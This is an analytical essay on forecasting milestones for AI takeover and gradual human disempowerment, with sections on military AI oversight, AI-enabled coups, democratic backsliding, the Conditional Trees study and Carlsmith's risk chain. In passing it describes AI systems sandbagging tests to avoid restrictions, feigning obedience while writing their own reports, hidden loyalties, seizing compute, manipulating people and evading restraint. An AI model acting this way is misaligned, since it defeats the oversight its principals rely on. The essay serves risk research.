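The Israeli military's Lavender system shows the problem with counting human reviews. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts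 examined each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a human approved every strike, but careful reviewers would have rejected about one name in ten.

### A promise of human control

After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). China said more generally in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). A narrower commitment had appeared in writing in November 2024, when the White House announced that President Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control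 over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A public breach of such a promise would be an excellent milestone, because few governments would admit to one lightly, but a secret breach would be very hard to detect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from the outside although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. An inspector can't tell by looking at a command centre whether the officer who presses the button has any real say in the decision.

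Under Bessent's wording, a government could also keep its promise while human control declined. Fujimoto and Benz describe a US military strategy with three stages, "sense", "make sense" and "act", in which AI works mostly in the middle stage, analysing information for commanders. A general who chooses between two options is involved in the decision, but an AI system that has already discarded five others may have more influence over it. Inspectors would learn more from logs of how long officers deliberated, what they saw and how often they asked for another option, but armies are unlikely to share these logs with their rivals.

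### People who take power through AI

Sometimes a person gains the power that an AI system appears to hold. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize a country. The report identifies three developments that would reduce the group's need for soldiers and officials who might refuse to help: leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. A secretly loyal system might also pass its loyalty on to the systems it helps build. The report covers both military coups and elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power.

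O'Keefe and his co-authors describe how this could begin inside an ordinary government. Human civil servants have reasons to resist an unlawful order, including conscience and the risk of prosecution under a later administration. Some also leak, which is how the public learned of the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. AI agents would by default have none of these reasons, and their developers would design them to keep secrets. O'Keefe and his colleagues propose research on whether government AI could report abuses to Congress or obey court orders automatically, and on which bureaucratic friction protects liberty. They don't oppose government use of AI, and some think it should be extensive.

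A fall in refusals or leaks might be a useful milestone because it could be an early sign of concentrated power. But both would also fall if a government behaved better, and leak counts miss abuses that nobody discloses.

### One milestone or two?

A successful coup leaves at least a few people in charge, so it is not an AI takeover. One reason to keep the two separate is that Carlsmith's model covers only power-seeking by AI systems, and adding coups would change what his probabilities mean. Another is that a safeguard against one can make the other easier. An AI system that always obeys its owner is reassuring to anyone worried about misalignment, but it is also what a would-be dictator needs. If an AI police system prevented a coup by refusing to arrest opposition candidates, a milestone that counts disobedience would record the refusal as a step towards AI takeover.

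But a human coup could lead to an AI takeover. An anonymous computer scientist who reviewed Carlsmith's report complained that it neglected the correlation between catastrophes from human misuse of AI and those from misalignment. A coup might remove the courts and journalists who would otherwise discover a misaligned system. It would also leave fewer people for that system to deceive.

Suppose a president replaces 10,000 tax inspectors and police officers with AI agents that answer only to her office. Staff complaints and leaks stop, and the agents carry out every order. She may now have more power than any of her predecessors, or the agents may be following her orders only while it suits them. Outsiders would see the same thing in both cases. As with companies' purchasing systems, she could test the agents by ordering them to give up computing power. But she has little reason to do this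 if she trusts them, and the agents would probably write the report on the results.

Forecasters could reasonably use the same early milestones for a coup and an AI takeover, and estimate the probability of each separately. Meeting the milestone "One official can direct the automated police without anyone else's approval" would raise the probability of a coup a good deal and that of an AI takeover somewhat. A forecasting question on administrative disempowerment needs to specify whether it covers coups, AI takeover or both.

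### Measuring whether voters still matter

Kulveit and colleagues suggest three political measures of human influence. The first is the complexity of legislation, which roughly indicates whether people can understand it. The second is the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and the security forces. The third is how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes.

The complexity of laws is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because tax codes were hard to understand long before AI. AI could also produce short, clear laws that politicians pass without much thought. A better test might be to choose legislators at random and ask them to explain, without AI assistance, what a bill from the previous week does and whom it affects.

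AI's role in lawmaking can be difficult to observe. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law that exempted residents from paying for stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The law was harmless and the other councillors were free to reject it, but they didn't know an AI had written it when they voted. A count of AI-written laws based on public records would not have included it, and a complete count would have given it the same weight as a law that weakened the courts.

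Influence over outcomes is closest to what matters, but measuring it takes judgement. If voters elect a party that promises to cut the use of AI in welfare offices and nothing has changed three years later, the reason could be a lost court case, a broken promise or officials who can no longer manage without AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that humans who review AI decisions may have to rely on more AI, so researchers should record how many reviews were done without AI.

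### The dispute over democratic backsliding

Political scientists already disagree about how to measure a lawful loss of democratic control. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks thousands of experts to rate countries on criteria such as judicial independence and media freedom. Its 2023 report concluded that the average person's level of democracy had fallen back to where it was in 1986, and that 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies. Both figures are weighted by population, so a single judgement about a large country can shift them substantially. When V-Dem reclassified India as an autocracy, about 1.4 billion people changed category.

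In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng checked whether the decline in experts' ratings of democracy also appeared in indicators that require less judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections, whether leaders get around term limits, and how many journalists governments jail or kill. Overall, they found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become stricter, perhaps because of so much worrying news, and used simulations to show that a gradual change in standards could produce the fall in average ratings. They did not rule out a real decline that only expert judgement can detect, but thought the existing evidence didn't justify claiming one.

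Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied that the objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means and disputed that bias explained the trend. Michael Miller argued in a separate reply that Little and Meng's approach fails within democracies in particular. Hungary illustrates the critics' point. In 2011 its parliament adopted a new constitution with the required two-thirds majority, then lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which let the government replace many senior judges at once. Elections still took place on schedule. An indicator based on election results would have recorded very little, since popular governments in healthy democracies get re-elected too.

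Albania's procurement figures have a similar weakness. Rama points out that tenders without open competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4%, and that only 23% of Albanian contracts attracted a single bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These are signs of progress, but companies that rig a tender can agree to submit several bids so that it looks competitive.

Neither side has a decisive argument. Simple counts can miss lawful erosion, as the critics say, but a decline that only experts can see could also mean that the experts' standards have changed. A takeover by delegation would be harder to judge than backsliding, because experts know roughly what a captured court looks like but have never seen a country lose control to AI. Their ratings might rise steeply after a year of alarming headlines about AI, even if counts of revoked powers and planted errors stayed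 flat.

V-Dem partly corrects for changing standards by having experts also rate descriptions of imaginary countries. AI researchers could write twenty such descriptions and ask a panel to rate the same twenty every year along with real governments. One might describe a country where an AI system sets prison sentences and judges overrule it in 3% of cases. If the ratings of the imaginary countries got worse, the panel would have become stricter. If only the ratings of real governments got worse, the decline would be harder to dismiss as a change in standards. The panel would have to rate the countries without consulting an AI system, because otherwise changes in the ratings might reflect changes in the system's advice.

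## How can one test whether a milestone is informative?

A panel of experts can rate milestones, just as it can rate governments. There are no past takeovers to test milestones against, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more useful, asks people how much they would change their forecast if a milestone happened.

### How much a forecaster expects to learn

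A milestone's value of information is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the final outcome by finding out whether the milestone happens. The value is high only if the milestone has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the forecast a lot. For example, a forecaster who gives a one-in-a-billion chance that an AI system will seize a country's nuclear weapons expects to learn almost nothing by watching for it, even though news of it would alarm almost anyone.

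McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, calculate this value from three probabilities: p, the forecaster's current probability of the final outcome; q, the probability of the milestone; and a, the probability of the outcome if the milestone happens. The probability of the outcome if the milestone doesn't happen, b, follows from these, because the two cases have to average out to p:

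b = (p − q × a) ÷ (1 − q)

value of information = q × D(a, p) + (1 − q) × D(b, p)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability is from an old one:

D(x, p) = x × ln(x ÷ p) + (1 − x) × ln((1 − x) ÷ (1 − p))

Some people are nearly certain to begin with and have little left to learn. To compare them with others, McCaslin and colleagues divide each person's result by the most that person could learn, which is what an infallible oracle would tell them:

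maximum = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster thinks humanity has a 10% chance of permanent disempowerment, and a national government has a 20% chance of trying and failing to take back a power it gave to an AI system. If that failure happened, she would raise her estimate of disempowerment to 30%, so if it doesn't happen she should lower it to 5%. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.1537 + 0.8 × 0.0167, or 0.0441. The maximum for a 10% estimate is 0.325, so she expects the milestone to resolve about 14% of her uncertainty. Her numbers also imply that the milestone has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of about 16%.

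### The Conditional Trees study

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewers asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly raise the interviewee's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

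Eight superforecasters gave each question about a minute's thought, then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI rated random selections from the shortlist, so each question received only four to six expert ratings. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. These are some of the average results, as percentages of the maximum:

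| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill over a million people and the world responds ineffectively, by 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment warning shot, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Power-seeking warning shot, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No highly capable AI system that experts believe is aligned, by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
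| OpenAI says it has solved the alignment of superintelligence, by mid-2027 (best question from the forecasting sites) | 0.28% | Not asked |
| AI systems make purchases on a large scale without human involvement, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones. The difference was statistically significant, but the comparison is a little unfair because people often choose questions on forecasting sites because they find them interesting, not as signs of something else.

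### Two attempts to observe a loss of control

The two warning-shot questions are rare attempts to define a non-violent loss of control precisely enough for a forecaster to settle. The answer to the administrative question is yes if, by 2030, AI systems do at least one of these things in some country:

- keep at least 1% of the population from all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets for a year or more, or keep domestic account holders from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long
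- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election, by stopping them from voting or throwing out their votes
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months, through travel bans or the loss of documents such as passports
- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
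- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain types or areas of housing or employment for at least a year.

These numbers are large. About 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a criminal conviction, and an AI system would have to exclude twice that share. But it could meet the criteria without defying anyone. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 on suspicion of financial crime. Ordinary fraud control would have met the criteria if AI systems had frozen those accounts, each had belonged to a different person, and all had stayed frozen for a year. The expert who suggested the milestone had also wanted to require significant harm and an inadequate response, but the final criteria include neither.

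For the power-seeking question, the developers of an AI system must try to disable or destroy it by 2050, either by choice or because a regulator forces them to. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop, so this figure doesn't measure damage or the cost of shutting it down. Before the attempt, the system must have done at least one of these things autonomously:

- taken a large amount of computing power
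- opened or taken control of a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- tried to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
- infiltrated the controls of infrastructure or a factory
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons
- tried to spread itself or get around attempts to restrain it
- carried out a cyberattack.

In 2023 the superforecasters gave this milestone a 38% chance of happening by 2050, and the experts gave it 54%. It may already have happened. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI then paused some of its training. A judge would have to decide whether pausing training counts as trying to disable a system. If it does, the milestone occurred 24 years before the deadline, through incidents that are only weak evidence of a takeover.

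Neither question would reliably catch a takeover along the paths that are hardest to track:

| Path | Administrative disempowerment | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation:** an AI system gives members of parliament slanted briefings. | No. Nobody loses access to anything. | Only if its developers find out and try to disable it. |
| **Economic pressure:** banks stop reviewing the loans their AI systems approve. | Not unless the systems also shut enough people out of their accounts, homes or jobs. | Not while the systems stay within their permissions. |
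| **Legitimate delegation:** a parliament lets an AI system run public services. | Yes, if the system bars enough people from voting or travelling. No, if it only allocates a budget. | Not while its developers are happy with it. |

The power-seeking question also depends on developers still being willing to act. If a company relied on its AI system too heavily to consider switching it off, the answer could remain "no" throughout a takeover.

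### Questions about slower change

The interviews did produce questions closer to these paths. One expert worried about AI systems directing the lives of tens of thousands of people. The writers turned this worry into a question about a survey, whose answer would be yes if at least 2% of Americans strongly agreed that they relied on an AI's advice for nearly every important decision and that the AI they used most knew what was best for them. The question did not reach the shortlist, so nobody spent 20 minutes rating it.

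A question about declining institutions did get a full rating. It asked whether, by 2050, donations by the richest Americans would fall sharply, corruption would rise in the United States or Europe, or autocracy would spread. Both groups rated it at about 0.25% of the maximum. The low rating is reasonable, since all of these changes could happen without AI.

The purchasing question comes closest to economic pressure. The superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing from its answer, but the experts ranked it second among the seven questions they rated with a 2030 deadline. The question can resolve yes if products that autonomously make complex purchases have a million users. Meta's Muse agent, with more than 10 million users, may already qualify, but its number of users is very little evidence of whether people could do without it.

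### Why a warning shot can raise or lower the risk

A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also frighten people into making AI safer. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard to control, with a 30% risk of takeover, or easy to control, with a 5% risk. The chance of a warning shot is 40% if AI is hard to control and 10% if it is easy. Without a warning shot, the risk of takeover is 15%. After a warning shot that everyone ignores, the risk is 25%. If people respond and halve the risk, it falls to 12.5%.

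If the response cut the risk by 40%, the risk would be 15% with or without a warning shot. The warning shot would then score zero on value of information, even though it revealed much about the danger and the response prevented many possible takeovers. A low score is therefore a poor reason to ignore a warning. It is better to ask about the event and the response together, as McCaslin and colleagues did in their question about a million deaths, or to ask about each separately.

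FRI found both effects in an earlier project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate in April and May 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups also said how they would react to "escalating warning shots", in which AI causes one disaster and then a worse one. On one version of the question, the worried group's median risk estimate was 17% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't.

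The experts in the Conditional Trees study, many of whom had also been in the worried group, reacted very differently to administrative disempowerment. On average, it would make them 1.9 times as worried about extinction. FRI's researchers suggest that people might respond less strongly to losing access to bank accounts or votes than to mass deaths, or that administrative disempowerment might be especially hard to reverse. They also warn that the contrast could be due to chance, because so few experts answered.

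That warning deserves a lot of weight because the reassuring effect depended on the question's wording, even within one project. On another version of the escalating-disasters question, the worried group's median was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't.

The absence of a warning shot can also change forecasts. If 2050 passed without a power-seeking warning shot, the experts in the Conditional Trees study would cut their estimates to about 0.6 times their current level. That reduction makes sense if dangerous systems are clumsy, but less so if Carlsmith is right that more capable systems will give fewer warnings.

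### Ratings are opinions

The superforecasters' average score for administrative disempowerment, 3.55% of the maximum, comes mostly from one of the eight forecasters. This person gave the milestone only a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did, which gives a score of 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. In the one-minute round two months earlier, the same person's answers gave a score of only 1.8%.

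Other ratings were also unstable. For the questions with a 2030 deadline, the superforecasters' quick ratings had almost no correlation with their careful ones, although for the later questions the two were nearly identical. None of the differences between questions' average ratings was statistically significant, so another eight superforecasters could easily rank the milestones differently.

A larger panel would solve only part of the problem, because value of information measures what people expect to learn, and they can be wrong about that. If nobody on a panel believes that AI could take over through manipulation, a milestone for manipulation will score close to zero however good it is. Rosenberg and colleagues asked sceptics and a worried group how their estimates of the risk would change if AI heavily influenced the result of a democratic election. The sceptics' median estimate would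 be 1% with such influence and 0.1% without it. The worried group's would be 20% with it and 21% without it, perhaps because they thought that AI could do this whether or not it was on course for a takeover.

Forecasters also struggle to give conditional probabilities. Many of the superforecasters' first answers were inconsistent, much like superforecasters' separate numbers for Carlsmith's premises. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same people again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether they change their forecasts as they said they would. Researchers can test the method faster on subjects where the final outcome arrives sooner, and FRI has also tried it on baseball games.

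### Informative about what?

McCaslin and colleagues' final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The answer would be no even if eight billion people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control of their future. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about how well a milestone tracks disempowerment without extinction.

A milestone can resolve much more uncertainty about disempowerment than about extinction. Take the forecaster who expected a government's failure to recover a power to resolve 14% of her uncertainty about disempowerment. Suppose she puts the risk of extinction at 2%, and would raise it only to 3% if the government failed. The same milestone would then resolve 0.6% of her uncertainty about extinction, so the study could have discarded it even though it was a good sign of a takeover.

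Rosenberg and colleagues used a somewhat broader final outcome, which included a collapse of the population or the economy lasting at least a million years. That still leaves out a takeover in which the economy booms. But they also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This question comes much closer to disempowerment, though some people might welcome such a change. A future study could use it as the final question, with the added conditions that people had not knowingly chosen the change and could not reverse it.

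### Forecasters' record on AI

A September 2025 follow-up to a 2022 FRI tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had greatly underestimated near-term AI progress, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve.

Forecasts of more distant events have been unstable. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that experts' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys only a year apart. How a survey frames the question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

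These errors matter because a forecaster who underestimates a milestone's probability will usually underestimate its value too. If the forecaster in the worked example gave the government's failure a 5% chance instead of 20%, the milestone's value would fall from 14% of the maximum to less than 3%.

Checking forecasts against benchmark scores doesn't test whether forecasters can recognise the signs of a takeover. Someone could badly underestimate AI progress and still be right that losing access to votes or bank accounts would be an alarming sign.

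### What should happen when an indicator moves?

Plans for using indicators differ in how much they commit people to do. Karnofsky's tripwires and IST's severity levels both call for a particular response. Sarma and colleagues instead recommend triggers that call for reassessment but don't dictate a policy. For example, if AI systems could complete weeks-long software projects on their own, or had automated more than half of AI research, planners would have to revise any assumption that very powerful AI was a long way off.

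An automatic response is faster and harder for a company to argue its way out of. But false alarms are harmful, and models have already scored lower on tests when they knew that high scores would lead to restrictions. Reassessment suits ambiguous milestones such as growing dependence on AI, although officials could reassess year after year and never act. A sensible compromise would be to have ambiguous milestones trigger an investigation with a deadline, and to automate only responses that are easy to reverse, such as cutting off a model's internet access.

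Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers were split on whether regulators should set "red lines", but almost all favoured more transparency. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, outsiders may not be able to tell when AI has automated half of AI research. The sample is not representative, since 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part.

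Sarma and colleagues also recommend combining several imperfect indicators instead of looking for a definitive one. The Conditional Trees study provides some support for this. In it, seven superforecasters considered every combination of four milestones: administrative disempowerment, power-seeking, a million deaths with an ineffective response, and cheap pathogens capable of causing extinction. Their estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four happened and fall to 0.3 times its current level if none did.

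Several indicators are less useful if they all measure the same thing. The number of businesses using AI and the amount they spend on it will probably rise together, so someone who knows one may learn little from the other. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests examining how much a forecaster can learn about one question from the answer to another. Forecasters could use this to remove duplicate indicators. Sarma and colleagues' two examples both measure what AI can do, so they would need to be combined with measures of whether people can still overrule it.

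Anyone can now forecast the Conditional Trees study's most informative questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), including how each would affect the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters, including panels on AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk (*About FRI*), but no public panel seems to regularly forecast permanent disempowerment without extinction. A new panel could begin with the discarded question about people who rely on an AI's advice for nearly every important decision.

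## How does the choice of milestones change a risk estimate?

A panel still has to combine its answers into an overall estimate, and a milestone can distort that estimate even if everyone rates it carefully. The full probability of a takeover (T) has one part for futures in which the milestone (M) happens and another for futures in which it doesn't:

P(T) = P(M) × P(T given M) + P(not M) × P(T given not M)

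A risk estimate built from a chain of required steps counts only the futures in which every step occurs and leaves out the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly separates futures with a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those without one, and notes that modellers can leave out a branch only if they explicitly assume its probability is zero.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that, which is why he would add a percentage point or two to his result. But none of his examples of what the premises miss is a takeover that causes less than a trillion dollars of damage. His examples are people deploying a misaligned system by accident, people building one out of scientific curiosity, and less capable systems seeking power.

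### The missing branch

The table shows how much such takeovers could add to the risk estimate. Each row uses one forecaster's credences for Carlsmith's first five premises. The last three columns add takeovers in worlds where the first three premises are true but the damage never happens, assuming a 5%, 20% or 40% chance of takeover in those worlds.

| | Chain only | Plus 5% | Plus 20% | Plus 40% |
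|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.4% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 13% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 16% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 45% | 45% | 47% |

Kokotajlo's estimate hardly changes because he is 90% sure of the damage, which leaves few worlds without it. The superforecasters give the damage only a 25% chance, so worlds without it are three times as likely as worlds with it. Including a 5% chance of takeover in the worlds without the damage makes the superforecasters' total risk estimate four times as large.

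They would probably choose a number below 5%, their estimate for worlds where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. A lack of damage often means the systems are safe or people are controlling them well. But even a 1% chance would raise their total from 0.5% to 0.8%.

The correction is small compared with Carlsmith's other uncertainty, since his result ranges from 1% to 40% when he varies the premises. If his extra one or two percentage points came entirely from takeovers without the damage, he would be assigning such takeovers a probability of roughly 14% to 29% in worlds where the first three premises are true and the fourth is false.

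He has a reason to give a lower estimate. In a reply to Soares, he argued that basically any story of existential catastrophe from AI implies a trillion dollars of damage. This is plausible if damage during the takeover itself counts, as in the invented story about ports, where most of the losses came after nobody could remove the system. The missing branch then has a probability close to zero, but only because the milestone can happen too late to be a warning. If the damage has to come early enough for people to respond, the branch's probability rises again.

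Takeovers can also happen even if some of the earlier premises are false. For example, Kulveit and colleagues' gradual path doesn't require AI systems to be hard to align. On Carlsmith's numbers, there is a 44% chance that people can build powerful systems but at least one of the incentives and the alignment difficulty is absent. If 5% of those worlds end in permanent disempowerment, that adds 2.2 percentage points to the risk, six times as much as a 5% chance adds in the worlds without damage. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out scenarios that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, so the product of his probabilities isn't the total risk of takeover.

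The smaller an estimate is, the more it depends on what the model leaves out. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes this point more generally, using safety assessments of particle physics experiments. A risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster assuming its main argument is correct. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the real risk is about one in a million.

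Thorstad's credences, for example, multiply to about a 0.00002% chance of disempowerment. He gives a 75% chance that people will be able to build the systems in question. If 0.1% of the worlds where they can build them ended in a gradual takeover that didn't fit the premises, the total risk would be more than 3,000 times as high. Thorstad might well reject the 0.1%, but his total estimate would then depend almost entirely on that judgement rather than on the premises he rated.

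### What silence is worth

A chain also exaggerates how reassuring it is when a milestone doesn't happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a takeover is under way, and is watching for a milestone with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Her new estimate depends on its sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | If the milestone appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 53% | 5.5% |
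| 10% | 18% | 9.5% |

Treating a milestone as a required step assumes that every takeover passes through it. With Carlsmith's numbers and an assumed 20% chance of takeover in worlds without the damage, the chance of takeover is 33% once his first three premises have come true. If the damage then doesn't happen, the chance falls to 20%. For a reader who relied only on his chain of premises, the estimate would start at 26% and fall to zero.

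The chain leaves out takeovers that happen without the damage, and the same takeovers make the absence of damage weaker evidence of safety. On these numbers, 79% of takeovers involve the damage, so the chain includes that share of the total risk (5.4% out of 6.9%). For the superforecasters, with a 5% chance of takeover without the damage, the share is only 25%. The share of takeovers in which people observe the milestone may be lower still, because damage can happen without anybody attributing it to AI in time.

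Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the forecaster's 10% consists of a 5% chance of an open takeover and a 5% chance of a covert one. An open takeover has a 50% chance of triggering the milestone each year, a covert one never triggers it, and there are no false alarms. Her estimate should fall to 7.7% after one quiet year and to 5.3% after ten. Another ten would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from a covert takeover, which the milestone can't detect.

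### Do more steps make the answer too low?

Forgetting alternative routes is one of three errors that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky groups under the name "multiple-stage fallacy". Another is failing to imagine how much one would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. The third is giving every step a moderate probability, so that the product shrinks as the list gets longer.

Yudkowsky gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. After Trump got through four, this method implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who gets through four such stages is probably stronger than Silver had thought, so from the start Silver should have given Trump a much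 higher chance of passing the later stages if he passed the earlier ones.

Soares suspects that something similar happened to Carlsmith. If people give each step about 50%, six steps multiply to 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Soares's own estimates were 77% with three premises and 69% with six, even though he was aware of the problem. He would also like to see survival broken into steps. If humanity needed three things to survive, with conditional chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, its chance of survival would be only 22.5%.

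Other reviewers also found that multiplying their probabilities gave a lower risk than they believed. Garfinkel's product was 0.4%, though he would have expected a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's was 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Takeovers without the damage could explain at most 5 points of that 21-point gap. The rest must come from other routes or from conditional probabilities that he thinks he set too low.

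Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, makes the related complaint that the premises encourage readers to ask whether some particular set of systems will disempower humanity, when the world stays safe only if nobody ever deploys such systems. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. Lifland would instead ask how likely the world is to reach a state where a catastrophe has become very unlikely. He compares this to a board game, in which players aim for positions that are likely to win instead of just avoiding bad moves.

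This suggests a different kind of milestone, such as inspectors being able to find and stop any dangerous system in the world. If that milestone were not reached, the risk would remain along every path, including covert ones. Carlsmith replied that the full set of good outcomes is too broad for his report, because it also depends on misuse of AI and on unrelated disasters. He agreed that the report could emphasise more strongly the need for a state in which nobody deploys dangerous systems.

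The programmer Jeff Kaufman defends multiplying steps in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had also criticised Kaufman's calculation of the chance that doctors will one day revive people whose bodies were frozen after death. Kaufman answers that he had used conditional probabilities and knew of only one likely route to success. He adds that businesses routinely multiply steps to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure. He concedes that it is hard to imagine having already seen several surprising things happen, but points out that two examples can't show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

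Carlsmith also notes that some events really do require many conditions, and that an argument with few steps may hide this. He told Soares that if one underlying cause connects several steps, the modeller should make that cause a separate step. For instance, the modeller could first estimate how likely AI abilities are to improve very suddenly, and then estimate damage and disempowerment separately with and without a sudden improvement. Carlsmith had also been considering raising his credence in disempowerment to reflect a closer connection with the damage.

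The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or otherwise disempower everyone. One of the estimate's five stages is a milestone. He thinks AI systems will probably have near misses, and he gives a 60% chance that people will then shut them down. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the stages don't sufficiently cover gradual disempowerment.

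Either problem could matter a lot. Suppose the 60% comes from a 75% chance of a near miss and an 80% chance that people respond by shutting the systems down. If covert systems made near misses only 25% likely, the total would double to 5.2%. It would also double if 3% of the remaining worlds with superintelligent AI ended in gradual disempowerment.

Harms also shows that a long list of things humanity must survive can make a disaster look likely. Somebody who gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, only because 99% felt modest, would be estimating a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

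The critics are probably right that people don't raise the probabilities of later steps enough, but that is a reason to check the answer rather than abandon the steps. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most over what happens after the damage, which a single overall number would not have shown. Asking each forecaster for a direct estimate as well, as Good Judgment did, is an easy way to check whether the probabilities they gave for the steps match their overall view.

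### Definitions that are too precise

An invented example shows how the over-precise definitions that Carlsmith warns about can distort a chain. Somebody believes there is a 26% chance of takeover, and considers two definitions of the damage:

| Milestone | Chance of milestone | Takeover if it happens | Takeover if it doesn't | Chain only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems do great harm while seeking power | 60% | 40% | 5% | 24% | 26% |
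| A court finds that AI systems seeking power did $1 trillion of damage in one year | 15% | 50% | 22% | 7.5% | 26% |

The total is the same, because defining a milestone doesn't affect what happens. But the chain falls from 24% to 7.5%, so someone comparing only the chains would think the second forecaster was much more optimistic.

The court's ruling still makes a better question for a forecasting site, because everyone would know when it happened. A modeller can use it safely by also estimating the chance of takeover without a ruling, which is no longer small enough to ignore.

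### When everyone knows the milestone

Publishing a milestone can change how people and AI systems behave. It may frighten people into acting, as a warning shot can. For example, Carlsmith thinks nuclear accidents contributed to a large fall in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

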